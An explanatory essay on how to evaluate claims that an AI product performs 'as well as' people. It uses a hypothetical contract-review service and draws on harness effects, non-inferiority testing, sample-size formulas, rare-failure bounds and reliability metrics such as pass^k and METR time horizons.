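Defects in scanned documents can reduce the share of problems a product finds by more than the difference between good and mediocre software. If a product finds 95% of the problems in clean text, but poor scans make one problem in ten unreadable to it, it will find 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, of them. A lawyer might read the smudged page correctly or ask for a better copy. A test on typed documents would not measure the lawyer's advantage.

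Bean and colleagues advise test designers to include the same question in several phrasings, because language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording that a person would ignore. The contract seller might have tested the software with a careful instruction written by its engineers, while an owner types "is this ok to sign".

### A tested system that differs from the one sold

An AI product consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness, which controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. In November 2026, the organisation ARC Prize listed GPT‑6.2 at 100% on its ARC-AGI-3 test, which is based on unfamiliar games. GPT‑6.2 got that score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to results that Mowshowitz quoted.

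ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the standard and adapted harnesses differ. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the model's memory.

| Model and tasks | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|
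| GPT‑5.6 Sol, July 2026, public tasks | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT‑6 Astra, September 2026, held-back tasks | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

These are GPT‑6 Astra's best scores with each harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapted harness, 34 percentage points higher than at maximum effort with the standard one. The information the model could retain affected its score more than its reasoning effort did.

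The July figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. It also estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same tasks. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored below that estimate with either harness.

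OpenAI argued that evaluations should use the same settings as ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. It has a commercial interest in the higher score, but the argument is sound for people who buy those products. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with labels.

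The labels are necessary because people mix the scores up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examined a widely repeated comparison that TNW had published itself. GPT‑6 Astra's 99.9% came from the adapted harness, while GPT‑5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol in about two months.

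The harness can also make a comparison with people unfair. ARC Prize ran GPT‑6 Astra in a third setup that let it write and run its own programs, and the model built small software libraries for some of the games. ARC Prize cautioned that these conditions differed from those of its human testers, who had neither a computer for writing code nor a scratch pad.

The contract seller's plans could differ in the same way. If only the $40 plan drops the earliest pages of long documents, a test of the premium version would miss the problem. NAD also considers whether an advertiser tested the product it sells. The seller should also report how much results vary between repeated runs, since a customer will probably upload a lease only once.

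### The AI alone, people using it, and the results of using it

Microsoft's MAI-DxO study compared doctors with an AI working alone. It did not test whether patients would make good decisions with the AI's help. Sellers often conflate three claims that need different tests.

| Claim | Who does the work in the test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews contracts as well as a lawyer | The software alone | Lawyers reviewing the same contracts |
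| With the AI, an owner can review contracts as well as a lawyer | Owners using the software | Lawyers reviewing the same contracts |
| Using the AI gets owners better contracts | Owners who receive the software at random | Similar owners who do what they usually do |

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford, found a large gap between the first two kinds of performance in medicine. Andrew Bean, who also led the benchmark review, and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. They asked them to identify a likely condition and decide what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any source they liked.

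When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Some users left out important symptoms, while others left a chatbot's correct suggestion out of their answer.

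The three models, GPT‑4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, came out in spring 2024, so the percentages don't describe the chatbots on sale in late 2026. Newer ones may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. But in the trial, neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how badly real users would do, so a company would need another trial with real people to show that the gap has closed.

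The third claim does not follow from either of the others. Owners who would otherwise sign without reading could get better contracts by using software that is clearly worse than a lawyer. Software as good as a lawyer might make no difference if owners skim its report and sign anyway, or if landlords refuse every change.

### What benchmarks can support

Benchmarks have advantages over realistic tests. A company can run one on every new version of its product, often in a few hours, and an outsider with the same tasks and settings can repeat the result. It is also easier to compare two products given the same test under the same conditions than two that worked for different clients. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Epoch's tasks take more work to evaluate than most standard benchmarks. In a test with only 11 tasks, one unusual task can have a lot of influence on the result.

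A narrow benchmark can fully support an equally narrow claim. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, despite the signs of contamination, and objected mainly when people used its results as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The contract seller could properly advertise that its software found 92% of the problems in a published set of 500 lease clauses. It would need to say that the set consists of separate clauses, because a buyer might otherwise assume the software was tested on whole leases.

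GPT‑6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's test. ARC Prize said the model surpassed human parity in using moves efficiently, but declined to call it AGI, noting that the test's games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

A benchmark can also stand in for a more expensive test once somebody has shown that systems that score higher on one tend to score higher on the other. If experts grade four versions of the contract reviewer on real leases, and the versions that score higher on the 500 clauses also do better on the leases, the seller has some reason to use the clauses for monthly checks. The link may weaken when engineers start adjusting the product to raise its clause score, so the seller should repeat the lease test after any major change.

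### A test for the contract reviewer

The test contracts should come from the service's customers. With their permission, the seller could give the outside researcher a list of recent uploads from which to draw 100 at random. If half the uploads are leases, 30% are supplier agreements and 20% are sales terms, the test should contain them in the same proportions. Customers who refuse may have more sensitive or complicated contracts, so the researcher should compare the withheld contracts with the sample by length and type.

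The researcher should use only unpublished contracts signed after the model's training data ends, and keep them secret afterwards. If another company supplies the underlying model, the terms must also prevent that company from training on the test documents. The researcher must remove names and addresses but should keep bad scans, handwritten changes and missing pages. Retyping everything would be easier, but it would remove difficulties that the test needs to include.

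Before reviewing a contract, both the software and the lawyers should receive whatever the customer originally wrote about it, even if that was only "please check". The lawyers may then ask questions of an assistant who has a fact sheet about the business. The software may do the same if the version on sale asks questions. If it doesn't, the lawyers have a real advantage that the test should measure.

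The researcher should buy the $40 plan through an ordinary account, without telling the seller which account it is, and leave the settings unchanged. The researcher should then run each contract through the product once and record the date and the product version.

The two experienced lawyers who grade the reviews should record four things:

- how many of the real problems the review found
- how many harmless clauses it flagged
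- whether a business owner could act on its advice
- whether they would send it to a client without changes.

The last question produces a figure that buyers can easily understand. If the graders would send 70% of the lawyers' reviews but only 45% of the software's, the slogan would not be justified, even if both found a similar number of problems.

Grading would cost more than the lawyers' reviews. Each contract has four reviews to grade, three by lawyers and one by the software. If two graders each need three hours per contract at $300 an hour, grading 100 contracts would cost 100 × 2 × 3 × $300, or $180,000, on top of the $135,000 for the lawyers' reviews. The seller could halve both amounts by using 50 contracts, but the result would be less certain.

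Because many readers will take the slogan to mean they can rely on the software alone, the seller also needs to test what owners do with its reports. The researcher could pay 200 small-business owners $100 each to consider a lease with a known trap. Half would read the software's report and half a lawyer's written review, and each would then choose to sign, ask for a change or seek more advice. If both documents identify the trap but far more readers of the software's report sign anyway, the report has not protected those owners from it.

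## Calculating whether a score shows equality with people

Suppose the seller of the contract reviewer runs a fair test, in which the graders count a review as right if it finds every serious problem in the contract. The software gets 91% of its contracts right and the lawyers get 90% of theirs. Both scores come from samples, and different contracts would have produced slightly different scores. So before the seller announces that its product matches lawyers, it has to work out how far behind them the software might really be.

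### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Researchers often compare two scores by calculating a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one they observed if the two sides were really equal. By convention, they call a gap statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher value means only that the data do not rule out equality, and they may not rule out a serious shortfall either.

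Suppose that in a very small study the software gets 15 of 20 contracts right and the lawyers get 18 of another 20. The software is 15 percentage points behind, but the gap is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in about 95% of such studies, runs from roughly -38 to +8 points. A standard that requires only "no significant difference" therefore lets a seller pass by testing too few contracts. Microsoft's 2018 definition of human parity in translation had the same weakness.

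The problem also affects large reviews. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of diagnosis. It found no significant difference between AI and non-expert physicians, with a gap of 0.6 points and a p-value of 0.93, according to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*. These figures imply an interval of very roughly 14 points in each direction, so the AI could have been much worse or much better than the non-experts. The AI was significantly worse than expert physicians, by 15.8 points.

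### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. They assume the new treatment is unacceptably worse than the old one, and drop that assumption only if the data rule it out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Drug companies mostly use this method when giving some patients a placebo would be unethical.

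The researchers first fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as "as good as". Let *A* be the share of contracts the AI gets right, *L* the lawyers' share, *n* the number of contracts on each side and *M* the margin. If the two sides review separate samples, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to another, is:

standard error = √( [*A*(1 − *A*) + *L*(1 − *L*)] ÷ *n* )

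The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The AI passes if the lower end is above minus the margin:

(*A* − *L*) − 1.96 × standard error > −*M*

With 200 contracts on each side, the standard error is √[(0.91 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 200], or about 2.9 points. The interval is 1 ± 5.7 points, or about -4.7 to +6.7. The software passes a 5-point margin, because -4.7 is above -5, but fails a 3-point margin, because -4.7 is below -3. Failing means that 200 contracts are too few to rule out a shortfall of 3 points, not that the software is worse than the lawyers.

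Passing a non-inferiority test does not show equality either. Suppose a study gives each side 10,000 contracts, and the software gets 89% right and the lawyers 90%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from -1.85 to -0.15 percentage points, so the software passes with a 3-point margin even though it is significantly worse. The FDA warns that a drug can pass without being "as effective or even nearly as effective" as the older drug, because the agency uses the test to establish that a new drug works at all. It adds that a study meant to show equivalence will usually need a smaller margin. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also lists non-inferiority and equivalence as separate aims. The drug industry's usual margins would therefore be too wide to support a seller's claim that its software performs "as well as a lawyer".

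The seller can claim that the software is better than lawyers only if the lower end of the interval is above zero. The seller can check this in the same study after the software passes the non-inferiority test, provided the seller fixed the margin beforehand.

### How many contracts the test needs

The seller in the example was lucky. If the software and the lawyers are both really 90% accurate, a study with 200 contracts on each side has only about a 38% chance of passing a 5-point margin. Researchers usually plan for a chance of at least 80%, which they call 80% power. For two equally good sides, the number needed on each is:

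*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*A*(1 − *A*) + *L*(1 − *L*)] ÷ *M*²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With 90% accuracy on both sides and a 5-point margin, *n* is 7.84 × 0.18 ÷ 0.05², or about 565 contracts per side. A 2-point margin needs about 3,530 per side, because dividing the margin by 2.5 multiplies the sample by 2.5², or 6.25.

Even a small true difference changes how many contracts the seller needs to test. For the 5-point margin, the seller needs about 370 contracts per side if the software is really 1 point better than the lawyers, and about 920 if it is 1 point worse.

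Running only a few benchmark questions saves money but makes small differences hard to detect. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked whether small subsets of a benchmark ranked pairs of AI models in the same order as the whole benchmark. With ten questions, no method of choosing them could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. Ranking models of similar ability often took 250 questions. A company that tests its system on a few dozen questions and claims that it matches people has used too small a test to detect the difference it is trying to measure.

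### Testing both sides on the same contracts

The cheapest improvement is to give the software and the lawyers the same contracts. Some contracts are hard for everyone, and when both sides review them, that difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose each of 200 contracts goes to the software and to one lawyer:

| | Lawyer right | Lawyer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 174 | 8 |
| **Software wrong** | 6 | 12 |

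The scores are still 91% and 90%, but only the 14 contracts on which the two sides differ affect the comparison, so the standard error falls to roughly √14 ÷ 200, or 1.9 points. The interval now runs from about -2.7 to +4.7, so the software passes the 3-point margin it failed before.

To plan the sample size, the seller replaces the term in square brackets in the formula with the share of contracts on which it expects the two sides to differ, which is 7% in this example.

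| Margin | Separate samples, contracts per side | Same contracts for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 565 | 220 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 610 |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 1,370 |

The test can use fewer contracts only if the AI system and the people tend to make mistakes on the same ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on 18% of contracts and the test would again need 565, although both could still be given the same contracts.

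### What widens the interval

These formulas only work if results are independent, but results in real tests are related in several ways. A company that ignores this will publish an interval that is too narrow.

Using only a few people is a common fault. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a review of 71 studies, found only eight that compared AI directly with physicians. In one, an AI system was 90.5% accurate and two neuroradiologists scored 57.5% and 70.0%. The AI clearly did better than those two doctors, but an interval for neuroradiologists in general, calculated from their scores alone, would run from 0 to 100%. Showing the two doctors thousands more scans would not help, because the sample would still contain only two people.

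Related questions have a similar effect. If the 200 contracts on each side come from 40 templates, with five contracts per template, a reviewer who misunderstands one contract will probably misunderstand the other four from that template. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of items in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 contracts provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones (200 ÷ 2.2). The interval for the original example then runs from about -7.5 to +9.5, and the software fails even the 5-point margin.

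Repeated runs of the AI can make a score look more precise than it is. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so running the software on each contract five times gives a better estimate of its typical performance. But the 1,000 results come from only 200 contracts, so the seller should average the five runs for each contract and calculate the interval from the 200 averages. The seller should not pick the best run, because a customer won't know which one that is.

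The interval does not capture all the uncertainty. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that phrasing, settings and context can shift an AI's performance systematically. Testing more contracts with the same wording would not reveal these shifts.

Disagreement between graders is a more serious problem. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* reports that two physicians judging lists of possible diagnoses agreed in 88.8% of cases. The study called this very good agreement, but the physicians still disagreed on about one case in nine. Random grading errors widen the confidence interval and make the two sides look more alike. Suppose lawyers are right 90% of the time and the software 84%, and graders mark one review in ten wrongly. The lawyers' measured score falls to 82% and the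 software's to 77.2%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, so a large enough study would pass the software if it allowed a 5-point gap.

The FDA gives the same warning about drug trials. Sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments, which makes a study fail if it is meant to show that one treatment is better, but makes a non-inferiority study pass.

A test that is too easy has the same effect, so the FDA wants evidence that a trial could have detected a difference if there had been one. The contract seller could provide this by having some business owners review the same contracts without help. If they also get 90% right, the tie between the software and the lawyers is little evidence that the software is as good as the lawyers.

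### Multi-reader, multi-case studies

Researchers who test AI for medical imaging have a standard way to allow for differences among both doctors and patients. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) each interpret the same scans (the cases). To test an AI as an assistant, researchers usually have each radiologist read the scans with and without it, often several weeks apart so that the radiologist forgets the images. To test the AI alone, they compare its results with the radiologists' on the same scans.

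The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. In a simple version with *R* readers and *C* cases, the squared standard error of the difference between the AI and the average reader is:

reader variation ÷ *R* + case variation ÷ *C* + remaining variation ÷ (*R* × *C*)

For the contract reviewer, suppose lawyers' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the reader variation is 25. Suppose also that the case variation is 375 and the remainder is 300. These two values are consistent with the earlier example, in which the software and a lawyer differed on 7% of contracts.

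| Lawyers | Contracts, all reviewed by every lawyer | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | ± 6.0 points |
| 5 | 400 | ± 4.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | ± 4.4 points |
| 20 | 400 | ± 2.9 points |

Quadrupling the number of lawyers narrows the interval more here than quadrupling the number of contracts. With five lawyers, the interval would still be ± 4.4 points even with an unlimited number of contracts.

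Having everyone review every case is practical when a scan takes minutes, but a lease takes a lawyer an hour and a half. The design proposed earlier, in which 30 lawyers review ten contracts each and each contract gets three reviews, is a cheaper compromise. Under the same assumptions, it gives an interval of about ± 4.6 points. If the software is as good as the lawyers, that study has only about a 56% chance of passing a 5-point margin. Doubling the study to 200 contracts, with 20 per lawyer, raises the chance to about 80% and the cost of reviewing and grading from $315,000 to $630,000.

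### Choosing the margin

Everything above depends on the margin, which no formula can supply. To set one, the FDA starts with the existing treatment's benefit. In pooled trials, streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after heart attacks by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points. A trial of a replacement drug had to rule out losing more than half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. Antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 points because antibiotics usually work far better than no treatment.

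Deciding how much of an older drug's benefit a new drug may lose is a clinical judgment. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the FDA's 2010 draft, calling this judgment "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood", and proposed requiring only that a new drug keep some of the older drug's effect. That may be enough to show that a drug works, but in contract review the same rule would let software count as equal to a lawyer when it was barely better than an owner reading the contract alone.

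Counting mistakes is a better way to judge a margin for contract review. If lawyers get 90% right, they make ten mistakes in 100 contracts, and a 5-point margin allows an AI system 15, or 50% more. If lawyers get 98% right, the same margin allows seven mistakes instead of two, which few café owners would call "as well as a lawyer". A 2-point margin on a 90% score allows 12 mistakes instead of ten, which is much easier to defend.

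The seller shouldn't choose the margin, because a wide one is cheaper to test and easier to pass. The outside researcher could ask a panel of small-business lawyers and business owners with no stake in the product how many extra missed problems per 100 contracts they would consider unimportant. The lawyers know what a missed clause can cost, and the owners would bear the loss. The researcher should record the answer and the reasons before anyone sees a score. The FDA does not accept a margin chosen after the results are known, since by then a company can pick one that its product passes.

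The FDA accepts that heart-drug trials rarely aim to show that a new drug keeps more than half of the existing drug's benefit, because stricter trials would be too large to run. Cost is a weaker excuse for a company advertising an AI system, because it can always make a smaller claim. If it can afford only a test that rules out gaps larger than 5 points, it can say that its system scores within 5 points of people.

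### Running many tests and advertising the best

A properly calculated interval can still mislead if the seller ran other tests and didn't report them. Suppose the software is exactly 5 points worse than lawyers. It has a 2.5% chance of passing any one test that allows a 5-point margin. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Reporting only the best of several versions can also mislead. If ten versions all have a true accuracy of 85% and the seller tries each on a different set of 200 contracts, the best will score about 89% on average.

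Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected the scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and found only 10.3% of the possible scores. A reader cannot distinguish a test a company never ran from one it ran and didn't publish, though most of the gaps probably have innocent causes, since developers have little reason to run a medical test on a model for writing software. Lin and Lin also show that closely related benchmarks gain influence in an average as their number grows, so a company could improve its overall result by adding several versions of a test its model does well on.

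The seller can guard against this by giving a dated plan to someone outside the company and then publishing every comparison with lawyers it runs. The plan should name the product version, the contracts, the main score and the margin. If the seller plans several main comparisons, it should use a wider interval for each, such as 97.5% instead of 95%. It can also choose its best version on one set of contracts and measure that version on another. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, does this when it compares AI systems with people.

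### What Metaculus's tie supports

Metaculus regularly has AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters predict the same events. For its spring 2026 tournament, it picked the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals did not answer, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions could not get a bot selected. It then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. When an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave it. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well.

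Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals won the summer comparison by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. This high p-value does not prove equality, because the two figures imply a 95% interval of about 6 points in each direction. At the end of the interval least favourable to the bots, they would typically have given about a 47% chance to events that the professionals gave 50%. At the other end, the bots would have been ahead by a similar amount.

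The result supports the claim that neither team clearly won the summer tournament. It is also good evidence of progress, because the bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. It does not establish that bots forecast as well as professionals. Metaculus likewise warned that its spring result, a gap of 1.25 points with an interval from -4.87 to +2.37, "should not be confused with a tie" because there were too few data to conclude that the true gap was zero.

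The summer result also doesn't support a claim about any single product, because the bot team pooled ten of the best systems. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. When Wilson ranked bots and people individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its caveats are that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. Overlapping intervals are a good reason not to declare a winner, but a claim of parity also needs a margin within which scores count as equal.

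Metaculus could test for parity by setting a margin before a future tournament. With a 3-point margin, and if scores varied as much from question to question as they did in spring, it would need about 290 shared questions for 80% power, compared with the 99 that the professionals answered in spring.

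## Measuring rare and severe failures

The software from the last section is more accurate than lawyers on average, reviewing 91% of contracts correctly compared with their 90%. That score counts all errors equally. Suppose 1% of the lawyers' errors are severe, meaning they could put the client out of business, compared with 10% of the software's errors.

| Per 10,000 contracts | Lawyers | Software |
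|---|---|---|
| Contracts with an error | 1,000 | 900 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 90 |
| Loss, at $200 per ordinary error and $50,000 per severe one | $698,000 | $4,662,000 |

The software makes fewer errors and causes almost seven times the loss.

A test of ordinary size can easily miss rare, severe errors. The software makes a severe error on 0.9% of contracts, so a 200-contract test has a (1 − 0.009)²⁰⁰, or about 16%, chance of finding none and about a 46% chance of finding no more than one. A seller could in good faith attribute a single severe error to bad luck.

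### How many clean results a low failure rate needs

A clean test still gives some information about the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* results in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

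*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if the seller finds no severe errors in 200 contracts, it can rule out only rates above about 150 per 10,000, which is 15 times the lawyers' rate. To support a claim of no more than 10 per 10,000, it needs 3,000 contracts without a severe error. A claimed rate of one in 100,000, like the one Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals, requires 300,000 outputs without a severe error. The same arithmetic determines how many miles an automated car must drive before anyone can judge its rate of fatal crashes.

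Software that only equals the lawyers will almost certainly fail this test. At a true rate of 10 per 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 contracts cleanly. Even at 2 per 10,000, five times better than the lawyers, its chance is only about 55%. A larger test can tolerate a few failures:

| Severe errors found | Upper bound on the rate | Contracts needed to support 10 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
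| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ *n* | 10,510 |

Software with a true rate of 2 per 10,000 would have about a 98% chance of passing the largest of these tests. The seller has to choose the test size beforehand, because adding contracts until the count looks good would invalidate the bound.

The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they miss one severe error in ten, finding none in 3,000 contracts provides only as much evidence as finding none in about 2,700 with perfect grading. The contracts must also be as varied as the customers' own.

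If a lawyer charges $450 to check each review, checking 3,000 contracts would cost $1.35 million and checking 300,000 would cost $135 million. Few sellers will pay that much to verify a very low failure rate, which is a good reason not to advertise one.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Industries where failures can kill people have worked on this problem for decades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields to design measurements for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion test hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure. Aviation therefore also relies on analysing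 how each part can fail and on flight software that does the same thing every time.

Language models don't behave so predictably. Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's reliability into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | A failure in contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | The software flags a clause on Monday and passes it on Tuesday |
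| Robustness | Whether performance survives rewording, changed formats and faulty tools | "Check this lease" works, but "is this ok to sign" doesn't |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | It is equally sure of its good and bad reviews |
| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how much harm follows | It tells an owner to sign an unlimited personal guarantee |

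For consistency of results, they run each task several times and calculate the share of successful runs, *p*. The score is the average across tasks of:

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if every run fails, because the metric measures repeatability separately from ability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, though this is true only once somebody knows which tasks those are.

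Robustness to wording is a simple ratio, capped at 1:

accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ accuracy with the original instructions

The formula for safety multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average because safety violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon". In the contract example, if only severe errors count as violations, with a severity of 1, the software scores 0.991 for safety and the lawyers 0.999. If both score 0.8 on the other three dimensions, averaging all four gives the software 0.848 and the lawyers 0.850, although the software makes nine times as many severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet.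 But 0.991 looks reassuring even on its own, so a seller should also publish the number of severe errors.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 research and file-handling tasks. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. In further rounds, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

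Over those two years of releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Every model was inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The newest models broke the rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

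Predictability matters most for severe errors, because good warnings can prevent them. If 80 of the software's 90 severe errors fell among the 1,000 reviews in which it was least confident, customers could take those contracts to a lawyer, and only ten severe errors would remain in the other 9,000 reviews. This requires the software to be less confident in its bad reviews than in its good ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Newer models generally discriminated better on τ-bench, but they showed no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse.

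Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, though they accept that a model that never errs would also be reliable. Their tests can show that newer models commit fewer ordinary violations, but are too small to show that any model is safe enough to work unsupervised. An agent that broke no rule on any of the 26 airline tasks could still break one on about 11% of similar tasks. The violation counts also rely on an AI judge, which may have made mistakes.

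### Succeeding on every run

A customer who sends 20 similar leases a year wants all 20 reviews to be right. τ-bench introduced a measure for this called passᵏ, the probability that an agent succeeds on every one of *k* runs. As Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, explains, if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

passᵏ = *p*ᵏ

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row and a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Gupta tested agents on simulated travel bookings. They succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and in both of two runs 75% of the time, close to the 76.6% expected if runs were independent. The test had only five travel tasks and used models that are now old, so it illustrates the calculation but provides little evidence about current agents.

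Companies sometimes report the opposite measure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@5 is 97%, while its pass⁵, the chance that all five attempts succeed, is 3%. Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can run each attempt and see which one works, but not to a café owner who has five different reviews of a lease and no way to check which is right.

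Real runs are rarely independent, and the pattern of failures affects whether repeated runs can catch mistakes. Suppose two products both succeed 90% of the time. The first succeeds on every run for 90% of contracts and fails on every run for the other 10%. The second has a 90% chance of success on each run, whatever the contract. The first has the better pass⁵, 90% against 59%, but running it again never corrects a mistake. With the second, five runs would almost certainly find a dangerous clause at least once, and the seller could combine their warnings, though this would produce more false alarms. A seller should therefore report how often the software fails on every run of the same contract, as well as how often it succeeds on every run.

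### What METR's 50% level hides

The best-known measure comparing AI with people uses a standard far below perfect reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

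That is extraordinary progress, but it doesn't mean that a company can hand over a 27-hour job and expect to get it back finished. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form, for a task that takes people time *t*:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quoted METR's estimates of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT‑5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures make *b* about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT‑5's horizon at 99% success would be about half a minute.

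Nobody should quote that last number as a measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, so the simple curve is a poor guide for short tasks. METR publishes no 99% horizon. METR (2026) explained that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is what the rule of three gives for a 1% failure rate. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the test. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

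The 50% figure also combines tasks an agent has mastered with tasks it can't do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT‑5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an employer would need to know which group a job belonged to.

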